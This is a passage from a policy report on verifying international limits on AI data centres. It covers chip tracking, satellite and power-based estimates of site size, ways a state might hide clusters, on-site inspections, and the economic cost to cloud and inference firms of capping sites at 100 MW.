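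Chips that report how their owners use them would reduce the need to know where every chip is. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would need two to five years to make the reporting mechanisms secure against states that cheat covertly. More than a year later, MIRI knew of no significant progress toward such mechanisms.

Governments could also track chip purchases by the companies that could train a leading model. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen own enough computing to do so, even across several sites. Cloud companies could share information to catch a customer who splits a run between them, and Rahman recommends tracing the money too. These measures suit runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A buyer who spends $10 million on 320 H100s wouldn't be among the dozen companies, and the purchase would be easy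 to overlook in an industry that invests hundreds of billions a year.

Whistleblowers are more useful the more people a project needs. A large network of hidden clusters would need technicians to install and maintain equipment at many locations, and any of them could report it. The MIRI draft would offer rewards and legal protection to those who do. Scher's paper on research restrictions calls whistleblower protection an easy first step because it needs no new technology. But two racks need only a few people, and the owner can choose loyal ones. If a government runs the secret project itself, a foreign promise of protection may not persuade anyone to take the risk.

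Inspectors could follow up on a report or a gap in the register. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence found at one cluster could lead inspectors to others in the same network. Rahman and Tajdari have built a classifier that uses measurements such as memory use and power consumption to tell whether a chip is training a model, but it works only on chips that inspectors can already reach. Random inspections would almost certainly miss two racks in a large country, and remote observation is unlikely to detect a cluster that small.

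MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a large illegal network from all these measures, especially since its new memory limit makes such a network more expensive. That seems reasonable for a project with many locations and employees. But a single cluster of a few hundred chips leaves far less evidence, and its owner might need to keep it secret for only a year.

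## Can a site's size be checked from outside?

A few hundred chips fit in a back room, but a 100 MW site gives off as much heat as 50,000 electric kettles, all of which has to leave the building. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this physical footprint among the main arguments for monitoring AI through its hardware, since data and algorithms are easy to copy and share but large-scale computing needs space and electricity.

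Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten ways to detect violations into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special hardware. They call the first group "national technical means", a term from arms control. A state can use these methods on its own, without waiting for a treaty.

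### What each signal measures

Most of what outsiders know about AI sites comes from ordinary satellite photographs. At 50 centimeters per pixel, an analyst can identify halls, substations and rows of generators, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. To count the small fans on a chiller, the analyst needs 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and clouds can block the view.

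Photographs are most useful during construction, before the roof goes on, because the foundations can reveal how many rows of racks the builder plans. They can also show that a builder is exaggerating. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. If an agreement froze sites at their size on some past date, inspectors could check owners' claims against archived images like these.

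It is harder to tell whether a finished building is running. At Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looks for vapor above the cooling towers, cars parked in front, and the colored streaks that spinning fans leave in an image. On March 5, 2026, one building had cooling towers but no vapor, and on May 12 its fans were turning. It could have come into full use at any time in the ten weeks between.

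Thermal cameras would help check a site's size, because roofs, chillers and substations all give off heat. The satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 with a resolution of 3.5 meters, enough to tell one large building from its neighbor. The Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research. Heat is evidence of heavy electricity use, but it doesn't show what the machines are doing. A report published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show that an ordinary data center in Pando, Uruguay, owned by the telephone company Antel, creates a heat island visible from space.

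Substations limit how much power a site can take from the grid. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two substations. The Federation's analyst saw a third in a satellite image, about as big as the 150 MW one, and inferred that it added another 150 MW. The utility's figures agree, but the utility had announced them months before the image was taken, so this was not a blind test. Estimates from substations can also be wrong because some substations serve neighboring buildings and others, particularly in China and the Gulf, are indoors.

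Utilities have better data than satellites because they meter their customers' power use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that a computing site draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A foreign government would need the utility's cooperation to see the meter records, and a site with its own gas turbines might barely appear in them.

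Permits can reveal the owner, the floor plan, and the number and size of the generators. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, whose combined capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power. It is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites, and Microsoft's Atlanta site has no backup generation for its accelerators. Owners may also exceed their permits. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although local permits would have allowed only 15. Outside the United States, such documents are often unavailable.

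Sales records can identify a site's owner even when nobody knows where the site is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) also proposes questioning data center suppliers, because a site needs many specialized parts besides chips. An order for large transformers or chillers from an unknown buyer would be worth following up, though factories buy them too.

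Chip supply can also show that a building is probably emptier than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* gives no location for the site and notes that China can build a building that size much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. Epoch AI's forecast for a new building at Horinger implies about 1.8 kW of IT power per Huawei chip, so a full gigawatt would take roughly 560,000 chips. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips to all its customers in the previous year.

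### From cooling towers to chips at Google's Omaha site

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing speed in several steps, which one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates:

1. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across.
2. Epoch AI has a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From the type of equipment and the size and number of fans, it calculates that the seven towers can remove 210.5 MW of heat, or about 30 MW each.
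3. Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so cooling capacity lies between IT power and total site power. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google, the building's IT power must be between 175 and 210 MW.
4. Each chip also needs a share of the power for its server and network. For Google's chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to include this share. If the chips were rated at 1 kW, for example, 175 MW would support about 100,000 of them.
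5. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each gives the computing speed.

For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents as of September 2026.

The second step can be checked against a permit that puts the cooling towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. Engineers count three gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies 211.7 MW. Epoch AI's figure is within 1% of that. The match confirms that the analysts read the towers correctly, but Google could have installed more cooling than its chips need.

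The method is less accurate elsewhere. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In others, it had only a reference value, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI estimates that the error is generally within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, which gives Omaha a range of about 170 to 330 MW.

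The largest known mistake came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin after mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The analysts noticed because the figure was far too high for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller error of the same kind. The first Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, and estimates for it ranged from 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW.

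Using more sources narrows the range of estimates. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power at Abilene, some based on cooling and others on chips or reported power. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Estimating a site's computing speed from its power is less certain, because images don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI infers the type from what it knows about each company's chips, and assumes they enter service three months after their sale. It believes Omaha has four types of Google TPU. By Epoch AI's figures, one megawatt of IT power supports about 480 H100-equivalents at Horinger, 840 at Omaha and 1,180 at Colossus 2. An analyst who knew a site's power exactly but didn't know which chips it used could be wrong about its speed by a factor of about 2.5.

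Some of the inputs aren't visible from above. At Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' planned capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which can be checked only from inside. Upgrades can also increase a site's computing speed much more than its power. Epoch AI expects Omaha's power to grow 1.7-fold by the third quarter of 2028 but its computing speed to grow 4.5-fold, so an observer who counted only cooling towers would miss most of the growth in computing speed.

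### How small a site can outsiders find?

All of this assumes the analyst knows where the site is. The MIRI authors' estimates for different sizes, in the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, are judgments based on the buildings' size and power use, not test results. *How to Catch a GPU* comes closest to testing them, and the last two columns below are mostly based on its analysis.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Judgment of the MIRI authors | Approximate power | Visible cooling equipment |
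|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 100–150 MW | Long rows of towers or chillers |
| 10,000 | Probably findable | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels |
| Under 100 | Difficult | Under 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioners |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters, but it stands out because it needs so much cooling for its size. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of large towers beside a small building is suspicious. A cluster with a hundredth of that computing speed fits in a 12-meter container, cooled by the kind of packaged units found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

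Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of software that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The software recognized every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. The results fit the judgments in the MIRI paper, but four misses is a very small number, and the largest missed site was only 3.2 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere between 3 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

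Satellite detection depends on a site's power and cooling, so more efficient chips make a site with the same computing speed harder to find. By NVIDIA's figures for Vera Rubin, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 6 MW when counted in 16-bit arithmetic and 3 MW in 8-bit. The lower figure is in the range where Clymer's software failed. The second category in the MIRI paper may soon be as uncertain as the third.

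The Federation of American Scientists is more skeptical about searching with satellites. Its analyst warns that even sites of 50 to 100 MW and above may look too generic to find without knowing their location. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a permit or a rumor. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Finding a data center in a known county is much easier than searching a whole country for one.

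### False alarms

A search's usefulness also depends on how many buildings it wrongly flags. If software scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have a thousand to rule out. If electricity records cleared 99% of those, ten would remain, few enough to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining the two methods for this reason. But both methods can wrongly flag the same building, such as a chemical plant with large cooling towers and a constant electricity demand.

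Ordinary data centers are the most obvious source of confusion. A 2023 study by Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (70% confidence interval), which was probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

Power records alone can't distinguish an AI site from a cryptocurrency mine, smelter, paper mill or chip factory, all of which run day and night. Cryptocurrency mines are also similar in size to the sites that a treaty might limit. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. The largest have up to 500 MW.

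Cooling is a better clue. Epoch AI does not count Horinger's northern zone as an AI site because it lacks the cooling capacity that AI chips need. A large hall with only loading bays and trucks around it is probably a warehouse. But an analyst who relies on visible cooling will miss some AI sites, because Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks use more power.

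Visiting the building would resolve most false alarms quickly, since a smelter looks nothing like a data center inside. But each mistaken accusation would make the accused government less willing to admit inspectors the next time.

### Sites designed to stay hidden

These detectability estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. The state could generate its own power and build underground or inside an existing factory.

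Sensors that pick up vibrations from pumps and fans can help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, and the owner can dampen the vibrations. Intercepting communications is unlikely to help much, because most of a training run's distinctive traffic stays on the site's internal network, which the owner can disconnect from the internet.

Chip production sets a rough upper bound on how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for after tracing as many owners as possible. This bound is loose because a single owner with all of those chips would have one of the largest sites in the world.

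A developer could also try to hide a site on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a submerged site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Undersea cables can easily deliver the 150 to 200 MW it would need, and seawater is an excellent coolant. Repairs are the main obstacle. Meta's Llama 3.1 run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and fixing common network faults requires someone to unplug a part or clean a fiber. Nobody could do that in a sealed capsule, so the owner would have to install many spare chips and links. The only commercial operator the paper identifies, China's Highlander, was using 2.3 MW in May 2026 at its Shanghai site, which isn't fully submerged.

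Thermal satellites would probably miss an underwater site once it was running, except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but it would be hard to tell what was making the noise. Satellites would be most likely to detect the site during construction. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, which carry transponders that report their positions, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site less likely than one underground or disguised as an industrial building.

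### What inspectors would add

Scher and Thiergart believe that physical inspections could start immediately because they need no new technology. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips, and install cameras to ensure that none are removed. A 100 MW site has about 440 racks, few enough to check every one. Inspectors could look up the chips' speed and memory by model number, so they could tell in a single visit whether a site complies with a limit on the number of chips, computing speed or memory, as long as the labels are genuine.

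A site's owner might hide extra chips behind a wall. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants against their declared designs, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for hidden rooms in data centers. They also suggest inspecting suspect sites for undeclared clusters, guided by satellite or infrared images. Data centers already use security cameras, so adding some for inspectors would be a fairly small change.

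Power meters can show that an owner has declared too few chips. If an owner declares 100 GB300 racks, the site should draw at most about 23 MW, including network equipment, cooling and losses. A reading of 40 MW would mean that something else was running. Meters would not detect undeclared chips that were switched off.

A limit on interconnect needs more continuous supervision. Inspectors would follow the cables out of each rack, compare them with the owner's network plan, and check the speed settings of the switches. But an owner can add a cable or change a setting minutes after the inspectors leave, so cameras would have to watch the network equipment all the time.

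Chips might one day report their own locations by answering messages from several servers. The delay in each reply would limit how far the chip could be from that server. At the speed of light in fiber, a chip that replies within one millisecond must be less than 100 kilometers away. This could help inspectors notice a chip that had moved to another country, but it is too imprecise to show which of two neighboring sites the chip is in. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could also fake its answers. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chip security must improve before anyone relies on this method.

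Checking what the chips do is much harder than counting them. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which the owner records all the work the chips do and shows that too little time is left over for a banned training run. Inspectors verify parts of this record, which they could do by rerunning a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust.

Inspectors could leave very little of the site's chip time unexplained. A 100 MW site filled with GB300s, running at 40% of its full 16-bit speed, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. The MIRI draft prohibits training at that level. To rule out one such run in a year, inspectors would have to account for 99.9% of the site's chip time. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would take 37 days, and accounting for 90% would be enough. If the owner could split the run over ten sites, the unexplained time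 at each site would have to be a tenth as long.

Measurements such as power draw could help distinguish training from inference. Baker and colleagues include this among their methods, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult if a state disguises its work. It might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could learn from it what each kind of work normally looks like.

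### What owners and governments fear to reveal

AI companies want to protect their models' parameters, training code and data. Anyone who copied the parameters would have the finished model without paying for its training. Companies also keep other details secret, such as which developer rents a given site. An exact chip count is sensitive too, because rivals could use it to estimate how fast a competitor can train its next model.

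Governments have to worry about foreigners entering buildings that may also be used for military work. A register of sites' exact locations could serve as a target list in a war. Teague and colleagues note that even without a treaty, strategies for deterring a rival from racing ahead depend on knowing where the rival's computing is. Despite its weaknesses, having chips report only their approximate location has the advantage of revealing less than a visit would.

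A limit on chips, computing speed or memory requires owners to reveal the least. Inspectors need the chips' model numbers, the number of chips and the floor plan, but no access to software. Checking a rule on what the chips may do is far more intrusive unless a trusted data center or secure hardware can protect the owner's secrets, and neither is ready for use against a hostile state.

### Matching limits to checks

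| What the agreement limits | From outside | With inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|
| Land or building area | Accurate measurement | Confirms what is inside |
| Installed power | Usually within a factor of 1.4 | Rack counts, equipment ratings and meters |
| Number of chips | Rough guess | Direct count |
| Computing speed or memory | Rough guess that depends on the type of chip | Count and model numbers |
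| Interconnect | No useful estimate | Cable and switch checks, with permanent cameras |
| Training across several sites | No useful estimate | Not yet reliable |
| Undeclared clusters of a few dozen chips | Almost never visible | Only where a lead directs inspectors |

Other states could therefore check a limit on area or, more roughly, on power without entering the site. They would need inspectors to check limits on chips, computing speed, memory and interconnect. To restrain a developer with many sites, a limit would also need a rule against combining sites for one training run, and nobody can yet reliably check compliance with such a rule.

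A power limit checked from outside also needs a wide margin for error. If the limit is 100 MW of IT power and Epoch AI's error range applies in both directions, roughly one in ten sites estimated at 140 MW would actually comply, and roughly one in ten estimated at 71 MW would be over the limit. An agreement could leave sites estimated below 70 MW alone, require an inspection between 70 and 140 MW, and treat anything higher as a violation unless the owner lets inspectors in to confirm that the site complies.

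## What would site limits cost cloud and inference companies?

Under a limit of 100 MW per site, a company that wants a gigawatt of AI computing has to build ten sites instead of one. It loses the savings that come with size, and it may have to wait longer for power.

### Why companies build big

Every site needs land, a grid connection and a cooling plant, and a larger site spreads the fixed part of these costs over more chips. Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, call these economies of scale strong. But they also find that capital cost depends more on installed power than on building size, which suggests that much of the cost grows in proportion to capacity.

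The saving from larger sites is hard to quantify. In two Epoch AI cost models, a 100 MW site costs $10.8 million per megawatt per year and a 1 GW site costs $8.5 million, or 21% less. But the 1 GW model also assumes different servers and uses newer prices, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from size.

Companies also build where electricity is cheap. The French AI developer Mistral, for example, committed €1.2 billion to a cluster in Sweden because of its low-cost and largely low-carbon power, according to the think tank interface. A site limit would stop a company from putting all its computing in the best location, although it could still build several sites in the same region if the treaty allowed them to be close together. The loss would be modest in any case. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report, estimate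 that electricity generally costs American AI data centers less than 10% of their annual revenue.

Buildings on a campus can also share guards, technicians and one set of permits. The savings on staff are poorly documented but probably small next to the cost of the chips. *How much does it cost to build an AI data center*, from the vendor Giga Energy, claims that factory-built modules reduce the labor needed on site. If that is true, it should help small sites as well as large ones.

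Delay matters more than any of these. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW American site worth roughly $10 billion to its owner over its lifetime. In the model, a one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, and doubling electricity prices costs $441 million. Delay is expensive because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

A developer with ten sites has to arrange ten grid connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, and a typical German one takes 42. In North America, large transformers alone now take more than two years on average to arrive. But large campuses run late too. Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five gigawatt-scale sites to come online during the year, and by late November only three known sites had reached 1 GW.

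The last advantage of one large site is that its owner can give all of it to whichever use or customer pays best that month. OpenAI used more of its computing for research and training than for inference in 2024, but divided it about equally in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. An owner of ten smaller sites would keep most of this flexibility, but couldn't serve customers who need more than 100 MW in one place.

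### Replacing one campus with ten sites

Epoch AI estimates that a site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Giga Energy's range for a 100 MW site, $2.5 billion to $4 billion or more, is consistent with this estimate. Splitting the site barely affects the hardware cost, because the company buys the same racks. Fiber between the sites would add less than 1%, so nearly all of the extra capital cost would fall on the $14 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment.

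Nobody has reliable figures for how much that part would rise, so the table uses increases of 0%, 10% and 20%. For delays and electricity prices, it uses ten times the losses that Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated for one 100 MW site.

| Change from one 1 GW campus | Favorable case | Middle case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | No increase | +10%: $1.4 billion | +20%: $2.8 billion |
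| Average delay | None | 3 months: $1.8 billion | 1 year: $5.4 billion |
| Electricity price | No increase | +10%: $0.4 billion | +25%: $1.1 billion |
| Total loss | About zero | $3.6 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Share of lifetime value ($100 billion) | About zero | 3.6% | 9.3% |

In the middle case, the capital cost rises by about 3% and the running cost hardly changes. Epoch AI's assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year for a 1 GW site, so a 10% increase in the electricity price adds $59 million to a total annual cost of $8.5 billion.

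Delay accounts for half of the loss in the middle case and more than half in the unfavorable one. But ten small sites could open sooner than one large campus, because a utility may find 100 MW of spare capacity in ten places sooner than 1 GW in one. If they opened three months earlier, the gain would roughly cancel the higher costs of construction and power in the middle case. A company that ran out of good American locations and built one of its ten sites in Germany, however, would wait 18 months longer for that site, and the delay would cost about $880 million.

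The extra cost of splitting a campus depends less on the campus's total price than one might expect. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt from the investment firm Bernstein and one of $50–60 billion from NVIDIA. About $15 billion of Bernstein's total is for physical infrastructure, close to Epoch AI's $14 billion, so the extra cost of splitting would be about the same with either figure.

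Revenue matters much more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that customers pay $10 an hour for each GB200 unit and that the site sells 70% of its available hours. If prices fell, a delay would cost less and expensive electricity would matter more. They call their conclusions tentative, so the figures in the table are tentative too.

Customers would probably notice little. In the Carnegie model, a 5% increase in revenue raises the site's lifetime value by about 8.5%. The owner would therefore have to raise prices by about 2% to recover the loss in the middle case, and by 5% to 6% in the unfavorable case.

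All of this applies to a limit of 100 MW, which still allows sites that are large by ordinary standards. Much lower limits could cost far more per chip. For example, splitting a gigawatt of capacity into 1 MW sites would require a thousand buildings and a thousand grid connections.

### Which businesses would lose most

About half of AI computing now goes to inference, but the figure is rough and the evidence comes mainly from one company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* assumes a 40% share for inference. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's accounts show $7.5 billion in cost of revenue and $10.59 billion in R&D payments to Microsoft. Inference's share would be 41% if these amounts covered all of OpenAI's computing and nothing else, but cost of revenue includes other expenses and OpenAI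 also had other suppliers.

Futurum (2026), a market research firm, estimates that inference receives more spending on AI platform infrastructure than training, which accounts for 41.4%. This is a share of spending, not of chips. R&D also includes many experiments and the generation of practice answers for reinforcement learning, so final training runs use much less than half of computing. A limit on site size would restrict all of these uses, regardless of what the treaty is meant to prevent.

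**Frontier training.** If developers may link their sites, their loss is mostly the few percent in the table. If the treaty counts linked sites as one, they lose the ability to finish large runs quickly, and spending more on buildings can't restore it. That loss is intentional, but companies would still count it because a stronger model brings in more customers and helps to build the next one.

Large-scale inference loses the least from being split across sites. One copy of a model needs only one rack or a few, and a 100 MW site has about 440 racks. Aykut and colleagues describe inference as a regional business that has to be close to its users, while they expect training to stay in a few central places. The operator does lose some ability to share spare capacity, because a full site needs some extra software to send requests to another.

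**General cloud.** The effect on cloud companies depends on what the limit counts. A power limit would also restrict buildings full of ordinary servers. A limit on AI computing speed would leave those buildings alone but force a cloud company to ration the AI computing allowed at each site among its customers. Epoch AI calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

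Many cloud and inference customers have nothing to do with frontier training. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 39% of the world total of 15.7 million. The rest went to other companies and uses, such as cloud rentals, and even the 39% includes inference. A site limit would therefore impose its costs mostly on computing that isn't used to train the strongest models.

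A small provider with one 20 MW site would already comply with a 100 MW limit, and it might gain customers who can no longer rent a huge cluster from a larger rival. But it might also face new competition for land and power. A large company that once would have looked for a one-gigawatt site in the countryside would instead look for ten medium-sized sites, and it could outbid a small provider for all of them. Reporting and inspections would also be a greater burden for a company with few employees.

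### Four places that restricted data centers

Governments have already restricted large data centers for local reasons, mainly to protect land and electricity grids. Most of these restrictions stopped or delayed new sites rather than splitting them into smaller ones, so they are better evidence about delays and investor reactions than about the cost of a size limit.

The Netherlands came closest to a size limit. According to a minister's written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen*, 2026), the government blocked new hyperscale data centers, the giant sites of the largest cloud companies, for nine months starting on February 16, 2022. It extended the block twice, and a permanent rule took effect on January 1, 2024. The rule applies to sites with both more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a grid connection of at least 70 MW. The original block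 exempted two locations.

The Dutch drafters anticipated some forms of evasion. Buildings that function together as a single entity count as one data center, according to CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*. The freeze also covered large sites whose owners rent out the space, as Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch government halts hyperscale data centers pending new rules* reports, so a company could not avoid it by renting instead of owning.

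But the rule applies only to sites that exceed both thresholds. In Amsterdam, a developer is planning three 33 MW towers for Microsoft. Their total of 99 MW is well above the power threshold, but their floor area is less than 10 hectares, so the national rule does not cover them. The developer had also applied for its building permit in 2019, long before the freeze. AI sites could fit much more power below the floor area threshold. If 10 MW of AI chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, a building just under 10 hectares could hold around 500 MW.

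The Dutch rule seems to have redirected or delayed some investment without ending it. NL Times reports that the country has three hyperscale data centers operating. Industry representatives say the government acted too late to stop at least seven more, including the one in Amsterdam. The count uses "hyperscale" more loosely than the law does. Meta dropped its plan for a site in Zeewolde a few months after the freeze began, but the plan was already controversial, so the freeze may not have been the reason.

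Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 to save land and electricity, and ended the pause in 2022. In 2023 it allowed four operators to add a total of about 80 MW. Meanwhile, developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, where DayOne Nusajaya is now the largest known AI site outside the United States. Aykut and colleagues list Malaysia among the emerging economies that attract the most foreign investment in data centers. They also point to its streamlined permits, so Singapore's pause was probably only part of the reason for Johor's growth.

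Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, effectively stopped offering connections to new data centers around Dublin in early 2022 and expected the capacity shortage to last until 2028. Companies that already had contracts kept building, and data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. The restriction therefore limited new entrants more than overall growth. A site limit that exempts existing contracts could have the same effect.

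Texas imposed the most recent pause on August 3, 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center project waiting for a grid connection. Companies had asked for 474 GW of new power, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* warns that connection queues like this one overstate real demand because developers file speculative and duplicate requests.

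Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation*, 2026). The pause therefore applied to a 100 MW site as well as a 1 GW site, but not to a 70 MW site. The state's audit of these projects covers 250 to 300 of them, which would need 200 GW, more than twice the grid's record peak (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). According to Utility Dive, ERCOT aimed to deliver its report around December 10 and said its grid study would miss the April 2027 deadline.

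It is too early to measure what the pause did to investment in Texas. Companies have publicly said they are willing to comply (Warner and Thornton 2026). Lawyers at Pillsbury advise developers to treat the audit as a condition for financing, customer contracts and construction schedules. In the Carnegie model, four months of waiting would cost the owner of a finished 100 MW site between $178 million and $353 million. Projects years from completion may lose nothing if the audit runs alongside construction.

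These cases suggest that a country acting alone would push investment elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States second of ten countries for the value of a new AI site, but a one-year delay there would drop it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. An international limit would leave companies fewer places to go, but it would make any large country outside the agreement much more attractive.

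### Possible gains

Smaller sites would reduce the strain on local substations and power lines, since no single place would have to supply a gigawatt, but they would not reduce total demand. Ten 100 MW sites on the Texas grid need as much generation as one 1 GW campus, so they would ease demand on that grid only if some were built in other regions instead. Aykut and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI data centers could raise retail electricity prices by 8–9% by 2030 if grids and renewable energy fail to keep up. A site limit would do little to prevent that increase unless it also slowed the overall growth of AI computing.

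Site limits would spread the tax revenue from data centers across more places. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has a large cluster of data centers, expected nearly $900 million in tax revenue from them in the 2025 fiscal year. The noise, land use and construction traffic would also spread to more places, so ten communities may object instead of one.

The possible gain for small providers is just as uncertain. Site limits don't restrict how many sites a company can own, so if ten smaller sites replaced one large one, the five largest cloud companies could own all ten as easily as the original. To help smaller companies, governments would need to limit each owner's share of the market, which is a matter for competition law.

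### An exemption for inference

Negotiators could try to spare inference companies by letting inference-only sites exceed the limit. An owner would apply for the exemption before construction, name the site's customers and accept permanent monitoring. Each rack would have a tight limit on the data it can exchange with other racks, and inspectors would check every new set of parameters the owner loads.

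Governments would need new powers before they could start enforcing site limits. The Dutch minister told parliament that data center customers do not have to report what they use the servers for, and that the government did not know what Microsoft planned to do in Amsterdam.

The simplest abuse would be to build an exempt site and convert it to training later. A 1 GW site holds about 800,000 H100-equivalents. If its owner removed the network limits, the site, running at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, could repeat Grok 4's training in about nine days. Inspectors would have to notice the conversion within days, and their governments would have to respond almost as fast.

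Leaving out the fast network between racks would be safer than installing it and slowing it down. The owner of a site without such a network would have to buy switches, adapters and cables for thousands of racks before starting a large training run, and suppliers could report the order. The owner would also save money at the start, but could not switch the site to training when demand from users fell.

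A developer could also generate practice answers or synthetic text at an exempt site and train on them at a site within the limit, without breaking the terms of the exemption. To prevent this, the exemption would have to cover only answers to outside customers, and inspectors would need a way to tell those customers from the developer's own staff or a friendly company that resells the output.

Whether an exemption is worth these risks depends on how low the limit is. At 100 MW, inference companies hardly need an exemption, because they can split their sites at a cost of a few percent. It would mostly benefit owners who want the option of training on a larger site later. If the limit were as low as 16 H100-equivalents, a small part of one rack, efficient inference would be impossible without an exemption, and negotiators would have to accept the monitoring that goes with it.

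## What happened when treaties limited nuclear, chemical and military sites?

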